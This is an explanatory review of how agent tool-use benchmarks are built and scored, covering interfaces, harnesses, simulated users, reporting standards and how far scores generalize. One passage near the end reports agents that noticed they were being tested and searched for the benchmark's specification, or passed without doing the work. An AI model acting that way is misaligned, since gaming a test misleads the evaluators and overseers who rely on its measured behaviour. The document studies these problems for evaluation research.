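*Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) kept the tasks fixed while varying how the agent used tools. It used 174 tasks from TheAgentCompany, which simulates a software firm, and 480 banking, consulting and legal tasks from APEX-Agents. With typed tools, the agent makes structured calls to a fixed catalog. With Bash, a command line, it can write and run its own programs. In programmatic tool calling, the model writes a program that can loop over the catalog's tools and pass results between them, but the program can act only through those tools.

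| Interface | TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed tools | 24.1% | 25.3% | 24.2% | 23.3% |
| Programmatic tool calling | 29.9% | 24.1% | 22.3% | 20.6% |
| Bash | 50.6% | 47.7% | 30.0% | 28.3% |
| Bash and typed tools | 50.0% | 47.7% | 29.8% | 29.6% |

On TheAgentCompany, replacing typed tools with Bash roughly doubled both models' pass rates, while the two models were never more than 6 points apart under the same interface. Bash probably helped because it let the agents do things that the typed tools did not allow. Writing code alone does not explain the gain, since agents that wrote programs limited to the typed tools did about as well as agents that called those tools directly.

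Bash's lead over typed tools depends on how good those tools are. TheAgentCompany has no typed tools for language models, so Mak and colleagues wrote 60 themselves, and a better set might have narrowed the gap. On APEX-Agents, they used the benchmark's own tools, and Bash led by only 5 to 6 points.

The interface also determines what counts as a step. A typical Bash call on TheAgentCompany contained four commands, so work that takes several typed calls may take only one Bash call. Saying that an agent can handle "ten-call tasks" therefore means little without specifying the interface. Opus 4.8 also averaged 945,000 tokens per task with typed tools and 264,000 with Bash, so a tight token limit would penalize typed tools more.

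Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, compared tool calls written as code with structured calls for 14 models on 309 tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard. Eleven models did at least as well with code, and GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 72.2% to 82.8%. Three older models did much worse with code, including GPT-4o, which fell from 81.9% to 55.0%. These models tended to write the two characters `\n` instead of an actual line break, so their longer scripts failed to run.

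The study is weaker evidence about chains of dependent calls, because its functions only record their arguments and compute nothing. In a separate test with chains of 2 to 20 calls, a model writing a script had to work out each intermediate value itself and write it into the script. A model can do this for the area of a square but not for an order number that only a database can supply.

### One model in five harnesses

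*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant when a saved listing and a later email disagree. An agent passes a task only if it meets every correctness and safety requirement. It ran the models in five harnesses, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts per task at each level. With one model-harness pair left out, this made 84,600 runs.

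The best and worst models were typically 47.9 points apart within a harness, while the best and worst harnesses were typically 8.3 points apart for a given model. These ranges somewhat exaggerate the difference, because 18 models will usually span a wider range than five harnesses even if both vary equally. Assuming normal distributions, the standard deviations are about 13 points for models and 4 for harnesses. The choice of model still matters far more than the choice of harness when the options include weak models.

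Among the five highest-scoring models, the typical gap was 7.9 points between models and 9.6 points between harnesses. Koc and colleagues caution that selecting these five by score narrows the gap between models.

| Harness | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 55.4% | 63.0% | 53.2% | 56.6% | 54.1% |
| Codex | 64.7% | 60.0% | 63.6% | 56.8% | 63.7% |
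| Hermes | 64.7% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 60.6% | 61.1% |
| OpenClaw | 62.4% | 60.0% | 63.0% | 59.6% | 60.0% |
| Pi | 65.3% | 61.0% | 62.6% | 60.6% | 54.6% |
| Average | 62.5% | 61.9% | 61.4% | 58.8% | 58.7% |

Each of three models ranks first in at least one harness. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6 Astra by 7.6 points in Claude Code but trails it by 4.7 points in Codex. No harness is much better than the others overall, since their averages across 18 models range only from 42.2% to 44.7%. A harness's effect on the score depends on how well it works with the model. A model doesn't always score highest in its own company's harness. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.6% in Claude Code but 49.3% in both Hermes and OpenClaw.

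Small differences in the table may be noise. Koc and colleagues split each score into its three attempts, and the results typically had a standard deviation of about 2 points. With that much variation, five equally good harnesses would show a gap of nearly 3 points between best and worst by chance.

Some of the larger gaps between harnesses may come from runs that produced no output. Koc and colleagues used runs that failed every criterion as a rough sign of this. For Meta's Muse Wonder Full, these made up 18.9% of runs in Claude Code and at most 0.4% in any other harness. The model's pass rate was 38.1% in Claude Code and 56.0% in Pi. Without those runs, its Claude Code pass rate would be 47.0%, close to its overall average of 47.4%. The same adjustment shrinks Gemini 4 Carbon's gap between harnesses from 9.6 to 4.5 points. The published data do not show whether the model, the harness or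 the connection between them caused these failures.

Reasoning effort changed the ranking as well. GPT-6.2 Astra's average score across the harnesses ranked fifth at the lowest setting (50.5%) and first at the highest (66.4%). GPT-6 Astra gained 4.2 points over the same range, and Gemini 4 Carbon lost 4.1. A ranking at one effort setting, such as the medium setting that Li and colleagues used for most models on ThinkingBox, may not hold at another.

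Each harness has its own prompt, tools and software, so ShellBench cannot show which of these caused a difference in scores. Several of the researchers maintain OpenClaw, one of the five harnesses, but it ranked only third on average.

### What happens when a harness grows?

Companies keep adding to their harnesses. *EvoHarnessBench* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect by holding GPT-5 fixed and adding tools, skills or helper agents in stages. A skill is a written procedure that the agent can look up, and a helper is a specialist agent that a lead agent can delegate work to. Each stage kept everything from the one before, so every task solvable at one stage remained solvable at the next.

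Even so, GPT-5 became less successful on earlier tasks as the harness grew. Ke and colleagues call this "harness-induced forgetting", although the model has not changed. As with the distractor tools in FuncBenchGen, the agent has to search more options and can go wrong in more ways.

New tools can also help. On 454 business tasks, GPT-5 passed 26.0% when it had only the tools listed as necessary for each task, and 30.2% when it had the full catalog. The extra tools seem to have given it other ways to solve the tasks, but it used nearly three times as many tokens. A rising average can hide losses on particular tasks, so a company that adds tools to a working agent should rerun the old tasks separately.

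The evidence on helper agents is weaker. The project page for Salesforce's *EvoHarnessBench* lists the largest relative loss on earlier tasks as 34.7%, but an overview figure in the paper shows a 46.4% drop for helpers. The 34.7% comes from a set of 63 tasks, of which GPT-5 passed only about three (4% to 5%), so losing one or two of those would be a large relative drop. On the other set of tasks, adding helpers raised the pass rate from 6.5% to 8.8%, but that difference is well within the variation between runs.

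An agent may not use the skills it is offered. GPT-5 opened almost none of its skills, whereas GPT-5.5 in the Codex harness opened 82% when it was offered only the relevant ones. Ke and colleagues then applied GEPA, a method that rewrites an agent's instructions using feedback from practice tasks. GPT-5's pass rate on 148 tasks with skills rose from 18.9% to 24.1%, with no change to the model.

### One plain harness, or the best one for each model?

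Naik and colleagues ran every model on VAKRA in the same simple ReAct loop, which has no built-in planner and returns every error message to the model so it can correct itself. They argue that such a minimal loop leaves little room for engineering to affect the scores, so differences mainly reflect the models. A shared harness also lets researchers change one thing at a time, such as the length of a chain, while keeping everything else the same.

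The objection to giving every model the same harness is that the harness can still favor some of them. GPT-6.1 Sol would have finished 9.8 points behind Claude Fable 5.2 if ShellBench had used only Claude Code, but 3.6 points ahead if it had used only Codex. A plain loop may avoid design choices specific to one company's product, but it can still suit some models' training better than others'. Users, by contrast, can pick a harness that works well with their model.

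Taking each model's best result narrows the gap between the leaders. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 tie at 65.3%, GPT-6.1 Sol reaches 64.7% and Gemini 4 Carbon 63.7%. But the highest of five noisy scores is too high on average, by about 1.3 points if the harnesses are equally good and the noise is as large as in ShellBench. Spending longer tuning one model's harness also gives that model an unfair advantage. Researchers can reduce both problems by choosing the harness on separate practice tasks and giving every model the same tuning budget.

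Using the same harness for every model suits controlled experiments, while tuning the harness to each model gives a better estimate of what that model can achieve. Benchmark developers who can do only a little extra testing could at least run the leading models in a second harness to see whether their ranking changes.

### The simulated user

In ThinkingBox, GPT-5.4-mini plays the user. It receives the facts of the task and the visible conversation, but not the tool results or the database. Its instructions are to copy names, dates and numbers exactly, answer only what the agent has asked, and reply "I don't know" when it has no answer.

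Li and colleagues audited 19,390 of its messages, using two language models to flag those that contradicted the evidence or made an unsupported claim that could affect the task. When the models disagreed, they debated for up to five rounds. The models flagged 6.33% of the messages, but two human reviewers confirmed only about half of the flags they checked.

The true rate could be well below or above 6.33%. If about half of the flags are right and the models missed nothing, the rate is 3.3%. A check of 60 unflagged messages found no errors, but the error rate in that group could still be as high as 6%, which would bring the total to about 9%. The criterion can also miss repeated inventions, because once the user has invented a fact, it becomes part of the conversation and a later message can repeat it without being flagged.

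A simulated user may treat agents differently even when every agent is tested with the same one. A much higher share of its messages to GPT-5.4 were flagged than of its messages to Claude Opus 5. The agents may have caused some of this difference, since an agent that asks for more details gives the user more chances to invent them. Li and colleagues add that the simulated user belongs to the same model family as one of the agents, so they cannot rule out an effect of conversational style.

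These errors can raise or lower a score. A simulated user who makes up a booking number sends the agent to the wrong record, but one who confirms the agent's lucky guess instead of admitting ignorance makes the task easier. The share of faulty messages therefore doesn't show how much to correct the score. Rerunning some of the tasks with a different simulated user would be a more direct check.

In *SEATauBench*, Nguyen, Adila and colleagues (2026) translated τ²-bench into five languages and had DeepSeek-V4-Flash classify the errors of a simulated user, played by Qwen3-235B, as critical or benign. Critical errors depart from the customer's goal or cannot be undone, and benign errors do not prevent success. The critical error rate was 21.0% in English, 22.2% to 28.1% when only the conversation was in another language, and 23.1% to 30.8% when the tools, policies and data were translated too.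 If every critical error made the task impossible, even a perfect agent could score at most 79% in English.

Yet more user errors did not always mean much lower scores. The agents' average pass rate was 62% in English and 61% when only the conversation changed language. It fell to 51% with everything translated, but the agent's own critical errors also increased, from 38.3% to as much as 52.1% in the runs the judge examined. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the error rates as a diagnosis and do not claim they explain the drop. Translating only the tool descriptions, which did not change how the tools worked, gave an average of 55%, but this figure covers two agents rather than three.

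### What must a report state?

A score is reproducible only if someone else can rebuild the conditions that produced it.

| Part of the set-up | What to report |
|---|---|
| Model | exact version, provider, reasoning effort, temperature, token limits |
| Harness | version, system prompt, limits on turns and time, handling of errors |
| Tools | full list with descriptions, and whether the agent can run code |
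| Simulated user | model, prompt, settings, and the facts it may reveal |
| Tasks and grader | version of each, and the grader's model and prompt if it uses one |
| Runs | every attempt, including retries and excluded runs, with reasons |

Simple labels often don't fully describe a model's settings. ShellBench's three effort settings are low, medium and high for most models, but for three models, reasoning is off in one setting and on in the other two. Researchers also cannot always use the same settings for every model. Li and colleagues set the temperature to 1.0 for most agents but could not set it for o3-pro, which does not accept the parameter.

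Koc and colleagues report the exact version of each harness, including the public code release where there is one. But they do not have a final list of which runs counted, and their archived records reproduce the pass rates of only 79 of the 94 model-harness pairs. The first results, announced in November in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026), covered 12 models and 53,100 runs. The December version covers 19 models, so a reference to "the ShellBench results" is ambiguous without a date.

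### What does a low score rule out?

GPT-4.1 passed 98.1% of Patel and colleagues' chaining tasks when it used structured calls, but only 40.4% of the same tasks when it had to write code. The code score alone would understate its ability to plan a sequence of calls, because it planned the sequence correctly but wrote its line breaks incorrectly.

A low score shows that a model failed under certain conditions, but it might have succeeded with different tools, a different prompt or more reasoning. A high score supports a stronger conclusion, that the model can do the task in at least one set-up, as long as the grader is right and the agent took no shortcut.

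Elicitation is the search for conditions that bring out a model's best performance. Before concluding that a model lacks an ability, researchers should try several interfaces and harnesses, raise the reasoning effort, fix obvious formatting faults and improve the instructions on practice tasks. If the score stays low throughout, it is more likely that the model lacks the ability, though an untested set-up could still do better. No single remedy works everywhere. In Ke and colleagues' experiments, a memory of earlier practice tasks raised GPT-5's pass rate from 30.2% to 38.6% on one set of tasks, but on the other set the pass rate was 10.1% with the memory and 12.2% without it.

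## What does a score show about work outside the benchmark?

Suppose a hotel chain reads that Claude Opus 5 passes 66.5% of runs on ThinkingBox, the set of 507 business tasks, and wants to know how well the model would serve the chain's guests. The chain can judge this from the score only if performance carries over to other tasks of the same kind, to the chain's own tools and rules, and from simulated users to real ones. The chain also has to know how serious the consequences of a failure would be.

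If a benchmark covers the kinds of work a company does, the company mainly needs to know what share of its work falls in each domain. It can then multiply a model's pass rate in each domain by that share and add up the results. For a company whose requests are half retail and half booking, Li and colleagues' figures give an expected pass rate of 65.3% for Opus 5 and 72.2% for GPT-5.4, although Opus 5 has the higher overall score. To predict performance in a domain outside the benchmark, the company needs evidence that scores in one domain predict scores in another. To predict performance with real users and real consequences, it needs results from actual use.

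### Where the newest models stand

Several well-known benchmarks no longer distinguish between the leading models. Yano and colleagues measured pass rates above 98% for two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-397B, on the English version of the telecom tasks from τ²-bench. Its successor, τ³-bench, adds a banking domain and spoken conversations.

Scale AI runs MCP-Atlas, which has 1,000 tasks on 36 real MCP servers. Each task takes three to six tool calls, and in about a third of them the agent's next step depends on a condition. An answer passes if it covers at least 75% of the reference claims. On October 25, 2026, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had the highest score, 88.1%, give or take 1.95 points. Scale AI ranks one model below another only if their intervals do not overlap, so the top five models share first place.

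Claude Fable 5 passed 61.7% of runs and Claude Opus 4.8 passed 59.9% on the original version of Toolathlon, which covers work in 32 software applications. These figures come from Agentpedia, a website that summarized Anthropic's June 2026 system card.

The benchmark tables on the release pages *Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic) and *GPT-6 Astra* (OpenAI) leave out all three benchmarks. Both pages include AutomationBench, a test of business workflows on which models still differ widely.

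| Model | MCP-Atlas | AutomationBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | not listed | 53.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | not listed | 51.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | not listed | 41.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 31.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.8% | 26.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.8% | 18.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.3% | 17.4% |

Fable 5.1 scored 3.9 points higher than Fable 5 on MCP-Atlas and 14 points higher on AutomationBench. Fable 5.2 scored 20 points higher than Fable 5.1 on AutomationBench.

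### Whose failures are left at the top?

As agents improve, faults in the test cause a larger share of the remaining failures. On the 41 airline tasks that needed no repair, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 117 of 123 English runs, GLM-5.2 passed 116 and Qwen3.5-397B passed 115, so a single wrong verdict could change their order.

Yano and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Sol identify the cause of each failure in the Japanese version. GLM-5.2 failed 63 of 342 retail runs, and the judge attributed 23 of these failures to the agent, 36 to the simulated user and 4 to the evaluation itself. Qwen3.5-397B failed 51 runs, 29 of which the judge attributed to the agent. On the published score, Qwen3.5-397B leads by 3.5 points. If we leave out the failures attributed to the user or the evaluation, GLM-5.2 leads by 92.4% to 90.9%. The attribution depends on one language model's judgment, but it shows how easily such faults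 could reverse a small lead.

MCP-Atlas has a similar problem. Vaghasiya and colleagues audited 89 of its verdicts and disagreed with 13.5% of them, which is more than the 11.9% of tasks that Muse Spark 1.1 fails. The audit covered a different agent, so its error rate may not apply to Muse Spark 1.1. But if errors are anywhere near that common, the last few points on the leaderboard mean little until someone checks the failures by hand.

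### New tasks of the same kind

Scale AI has published half of the 1,000 MCP-Atlas tasks and keeps the other half private, which allows a direct test of the shortest inference, from public tasks to private tasks in the same benchmark. In the spring of 2026, it listed 20 models' pass rates on the public half and on the full set. Because the halves are the same size, a model's private score is twice its overall score minus its public score. GPT-5.4, for example, scored 75.4% on the public half and 70.6% overall, which puts its private score at 65.8%.

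Nineteen of the 20 models scored higher on the public tasks, and the average difference across all 20 was 5.6 points. Some models may have learned from the published tasks, but the public half could also be easier. OpenAI's o3-pro, a 2025 model, has one of the largest gaps (8.6 points), which fits better with the public half being easier. The agreement among 19 models adds little evidence, because they were all tested on the same two halves.

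The gap also varies between models. The original Muse Spark led GPT-5.5 by 3.0 points on the public half and by 10.8 on the private half. That 7.8-point change is only about twice its standard error, and it is one of the larger changes among the many pairs of models that could be compared, so part of it may be chance. Still, a company that tested the two models only on the public tasks would have seen a much smaller lead.

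### From one business domain to another

Three models scored within a percentage point of one another on ThinkingBox's retail tasks. Their scores in the other domains were very different.

| Domain | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 68.6% | 68.2% | 67.7% |
| Car insurance | 8.3% | 29.7% | 65.3% |
| Hotel and travel booking | 21.1% | 43.1% | 60.3% |
| Bank IT support | 35.7% | 44.9% | 59.1% |
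| Consulting IT and HR | 27.8% | 31.0% | 57.5% |

The standard errors are at most about 4 points, so chance cannot explain a fall from 68.6% to 8.3%. All five domains used the same kind of sandbox and simulated user, and the insurance tasks take barely more actions than the retail ones. One possible explanation is that tasks within a domain share a policy and tools, so an agent that misreads one important rule could fail most of the domain even if it handles tool calls well in general.

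Retail scores partly predict car insurance scores. A rank correlation is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Between retail and car insurance, it is 0.81 for the 14 models that Li and colleagues did not train, but only 0.32 for the seven with the highest overall scores. A retail test can therefore separate weak models from strong ones, but it is a poor way to choose among the leaders, which is what a company usually needs to do.

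### Why five domains say little about a sixth

Suppose the five domains are a random sample of business domains. Let B be the variance of an agent's true pass rate from one domain to another, and V the variance that comes from having a limited number of tasks in each. If we predict the pass rate in a new domain from the average of K measured domains, the variance of the prediction error is

B + (B + V)/K

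The first B accounts for how much easier or harder the new domain may be than average. The second term is the uncertainty in the average. More tasks per domain reduce only V, and more domains reduce only the second term.

For Claude Opus 5, V is about 17 squared percentage points and B about 106. With five domains, the variance is 131 and the standard deviation is 11.4 points. A 95% interval based on five values extends 2.78 standard deviations, or 32 points, each way, so the predicted score for a sixth domain ranges from 35% to 98%. Even with unlimited tasks in each of the five domains, the interval would extend 31 points each way. Spreading the same 500 or so tasks over twenty domains would reduce that to about 22 points each way.

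GPT-5.4's scores vary less across domains, and its interval runs from about 43% to 87%. Claude Opus 4.6's interval covers the entire scale, so its five scores are almost no help in predicting how it would do in a sixth domain.

These intervals may be too optimistic, because the five domains are not a random sample. Li and colleagues chose them because in all five, users give incomplete information, a policy limits what the agent may do, and success means changing the right records. The score on a sixth domain with those features might fall within the interval, but the calculation doesn't support predictions about work such as research or negotiation.

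### From English to other languages

In principle, translating a benchmark changes only the language of its tasks. On τ-bench's telecom tasks, GLM-5.2 passed 98.2% of runs in both English and Japanese. GPT-OSS-120B fell from 92.7% in English to 64.6% in Japanese, while GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 85.1% to 90.9%. GPT-OSS-120B therefore went from 7.6 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol in English to 26.3 points behind it in Japanese.

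Some of the change has causes other than the models' command of Japanese. τ-bench's prompt tells the agent to write in JSON, a format for structured data. Yano and colleagues found that in Japanese this instruction led Kimi-K3 to send customers JSON strings instead of ordinary replies. Its pass rate on the 80 retail tasks that needed no repair fell from 84.2% to 47.5%. The simulated user also seemed to follow its instructions less closely in Japanese.

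Nguyen and colleagues translated the conversation, tools, policies and data, and found that the average pass rate was 62% in English, 58% in Chinese and 45% in Thai. The ranking of domains also changed. Retail was Qwen3-235B's best domain in English, at 59%, and its worst in the translated versions, at 25%.

Those runs used machine translations that did not yet include 2,894 corrections reviewers later approved, so translation errors may account for some of the losses. Yano and colleagues used the same method to translate the retail tasks into Japanese and compared the result with their own Japanese version, which people had checked. The judge attributed 54 of GLM-5.2's failed runs to the evaluation in the machine-translated version and 4 in the checked one. The main cause was that the tool descriptions were in Japanese while the tools required English arguments. A company that wants an agent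 for Thai customers therefore needs a Thai test that Thai speakers have checked.

### From one benchmark to another

If benchmarks of multi-step tool use all measured the same general ability, they should rank models in roughly the same order. Eight models have scores on both MCP-Atlas and ThinkingBox.

| Model | MCP-Atlas | ThinkingBox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.8% | 66.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 82.3% | 57.4% |
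| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.8% | 61.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.8% | 32.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.6% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.6% | 65.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.5% | 59.2% |
| o3-pro | 44.5% | 19.3% |

Across eight models, the rank correlation between MCP-Atlas and ThinkingBox scores is 0.48. Without o3-pro, which is last on both, the correlation drops to 0.21. Claude Opus 4.6 beats Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 7 points on MCP-Atlas and trails it by 27 on ThinkingBox. Eight models are too few for a precise estimate, and the two benchmarks used different harnesses and reasoning settings. The tasks also differ, since MCP-Atlas mostly requires an agent to find and combine information, while ThinkingBox requires it to question a user, follow a policy and change records.

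*On Generalization in Agentic Tool Calling* (2025) reported an even larger gap for GPT-5, which scored 96.7% on τ²-bench's telecom tasks and 32.5% on the agent tasks in ACEBench, another test of tool use. This evidence is weak because the paper promotes a company's own reasoning system and takes most of its scores from earlier work, and because ACEBench used a different format for tool calls. For six of the seven rival models, the paper also lists the same airline and retail scores on τ²-bench as on τ-bench, which suggests a copying error.

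### Training toward a test

Training on similar tasks can raise a benchmark score without an equal gain elsewhere. After reinforcement learning with ThinkingBox's rewards, the small model Qwen3.5-9B improved from 19.9% to 41.9% on retail tasks but only from 1.2% to 2.4% on bank IT support. The larger Qwen3.8-27B instead gained more on bank IT support (14.5 points) than on retail (3.9 points). Scale Labs trained another small model on 3,000 tool-use examples from its own dataset and reported a significantly higher pass rate on MCP-Atlas. Such gains are real improvements at the kind of task in the training data, but to show that an agent has become better at using tools in general, developers would have to test it on benchmarks quite different from its training tasks.

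An agent may also recognize that it is being tested, or find a way to pass without doing the work. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that realized during a long web search that they were being tested and began looking for the benchmark's specification. In either case, the agent's behavior during the test is a less reliable guide to how it will behave in use.

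### What clean tasks leave out

Controlled tasks are useful because it is hard to compare agents on real requests. Nobody can restart a real customer's problem from the same state for a second agent, and often nobody knows the right answer. The collapse of Claude Opus 4.6 on car insurance is easy to see because every model was tested on the same 100 tasks with the same checks. On live requests, evaluators could have attributed it to a run of difficult customers.

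Critics argue that the steps that make a task easy to grade also remove much of what makes work hard. Li and colleagues discarded tasks with ambiguous goals or outcomes that a program could not verify. Their simulated customer cooperates and never changes its objective. Each domain's databases hold 72 to 231 rows in total, so an agent has few wrong records to confuse with the right one. MCP-Atlas likewise allows only tasks with a single correct outcome that stays the same over time.

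Scores are much lower on professional work. The tax benchmark in Surge AI's *DAYJOB* requires agents to investigate a client's records and notice issues the client may have overlooked. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passes on 10.8% of attempts. Claude Fable 5.1 passes on 9.6%, but scores 87.2% on MCP-Atlas.

Part of that difference comes from the benchmarks' pass thresholds. To pass, an attempt at a tax task must earn 95% of the points on its rubric, whereas an attempt at an MCP-Atlas task must satisfy 75% of the claims. Agentpedia reports a similar effect on a legal benchmark, where Fable 5 met 92.0% of the criteria on average but met all of them in only 16.9% of tasks. If an agent had an independent 92% chance of meeting each criterion, it would meet all of them about 17% of the time on tasks with 21 criteria. A low pass rate on professional work can therefore mean that the agent does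 most of each task correctly but rarely completes one without a mistake.

Critics are right that a pass rate on clean tasks does not predict the pass rate in real work, but the real rate is not necessarily lower. A simulated customer's errors can make a task harder than it would be with a real customer. A company may also be able to raise the rate by rewriting its tools, adjusting the harness to its own work and letting the agent ask a colleague.

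### Checking the prediction in use

A study of whether benchmark scores predict results in deployment would need several agents with known scores, handling comparable requests, and an independently measured outcome, such as whether a customer had to come back about the same problem. The choice of agents would matter because companies tend to deploy only models that already score well. Within such a narrow range, even a useful benchmark may show almost no correlation with results, as happened with retail and car insurance among the top seven models.

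The cost of failures can matter more than their number. Suppose a correctly handled request saves a company $4 and a harmful mistake costs it $40. An agent that succeeds on 66.5% of requests and makes a harmful mistake on all the rest loses $10.74 per request on average. A second agent with the same success rate makes harmful mistakes on 3% of requests and hands the remaining 30.5% to staff at no extra cost, so it saves an average of $1.46 per request. Both agents could have the same pass rate on a benchmark that marks every unfinished task as a failure.

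A company can measure these rates on its own work before it lets an agent change anything. It can have the agent propose actions for real requests while employees handle them as usual, then compare its proposals with what the employees did. If 300 representative requests produce no harmful proposal, the true rate is probably below 1%. Because customers talk only to the employees, this trial doesn't show how they would respond to the agent. A small supervised release, limited at first to actions that staff can undo, would test that.
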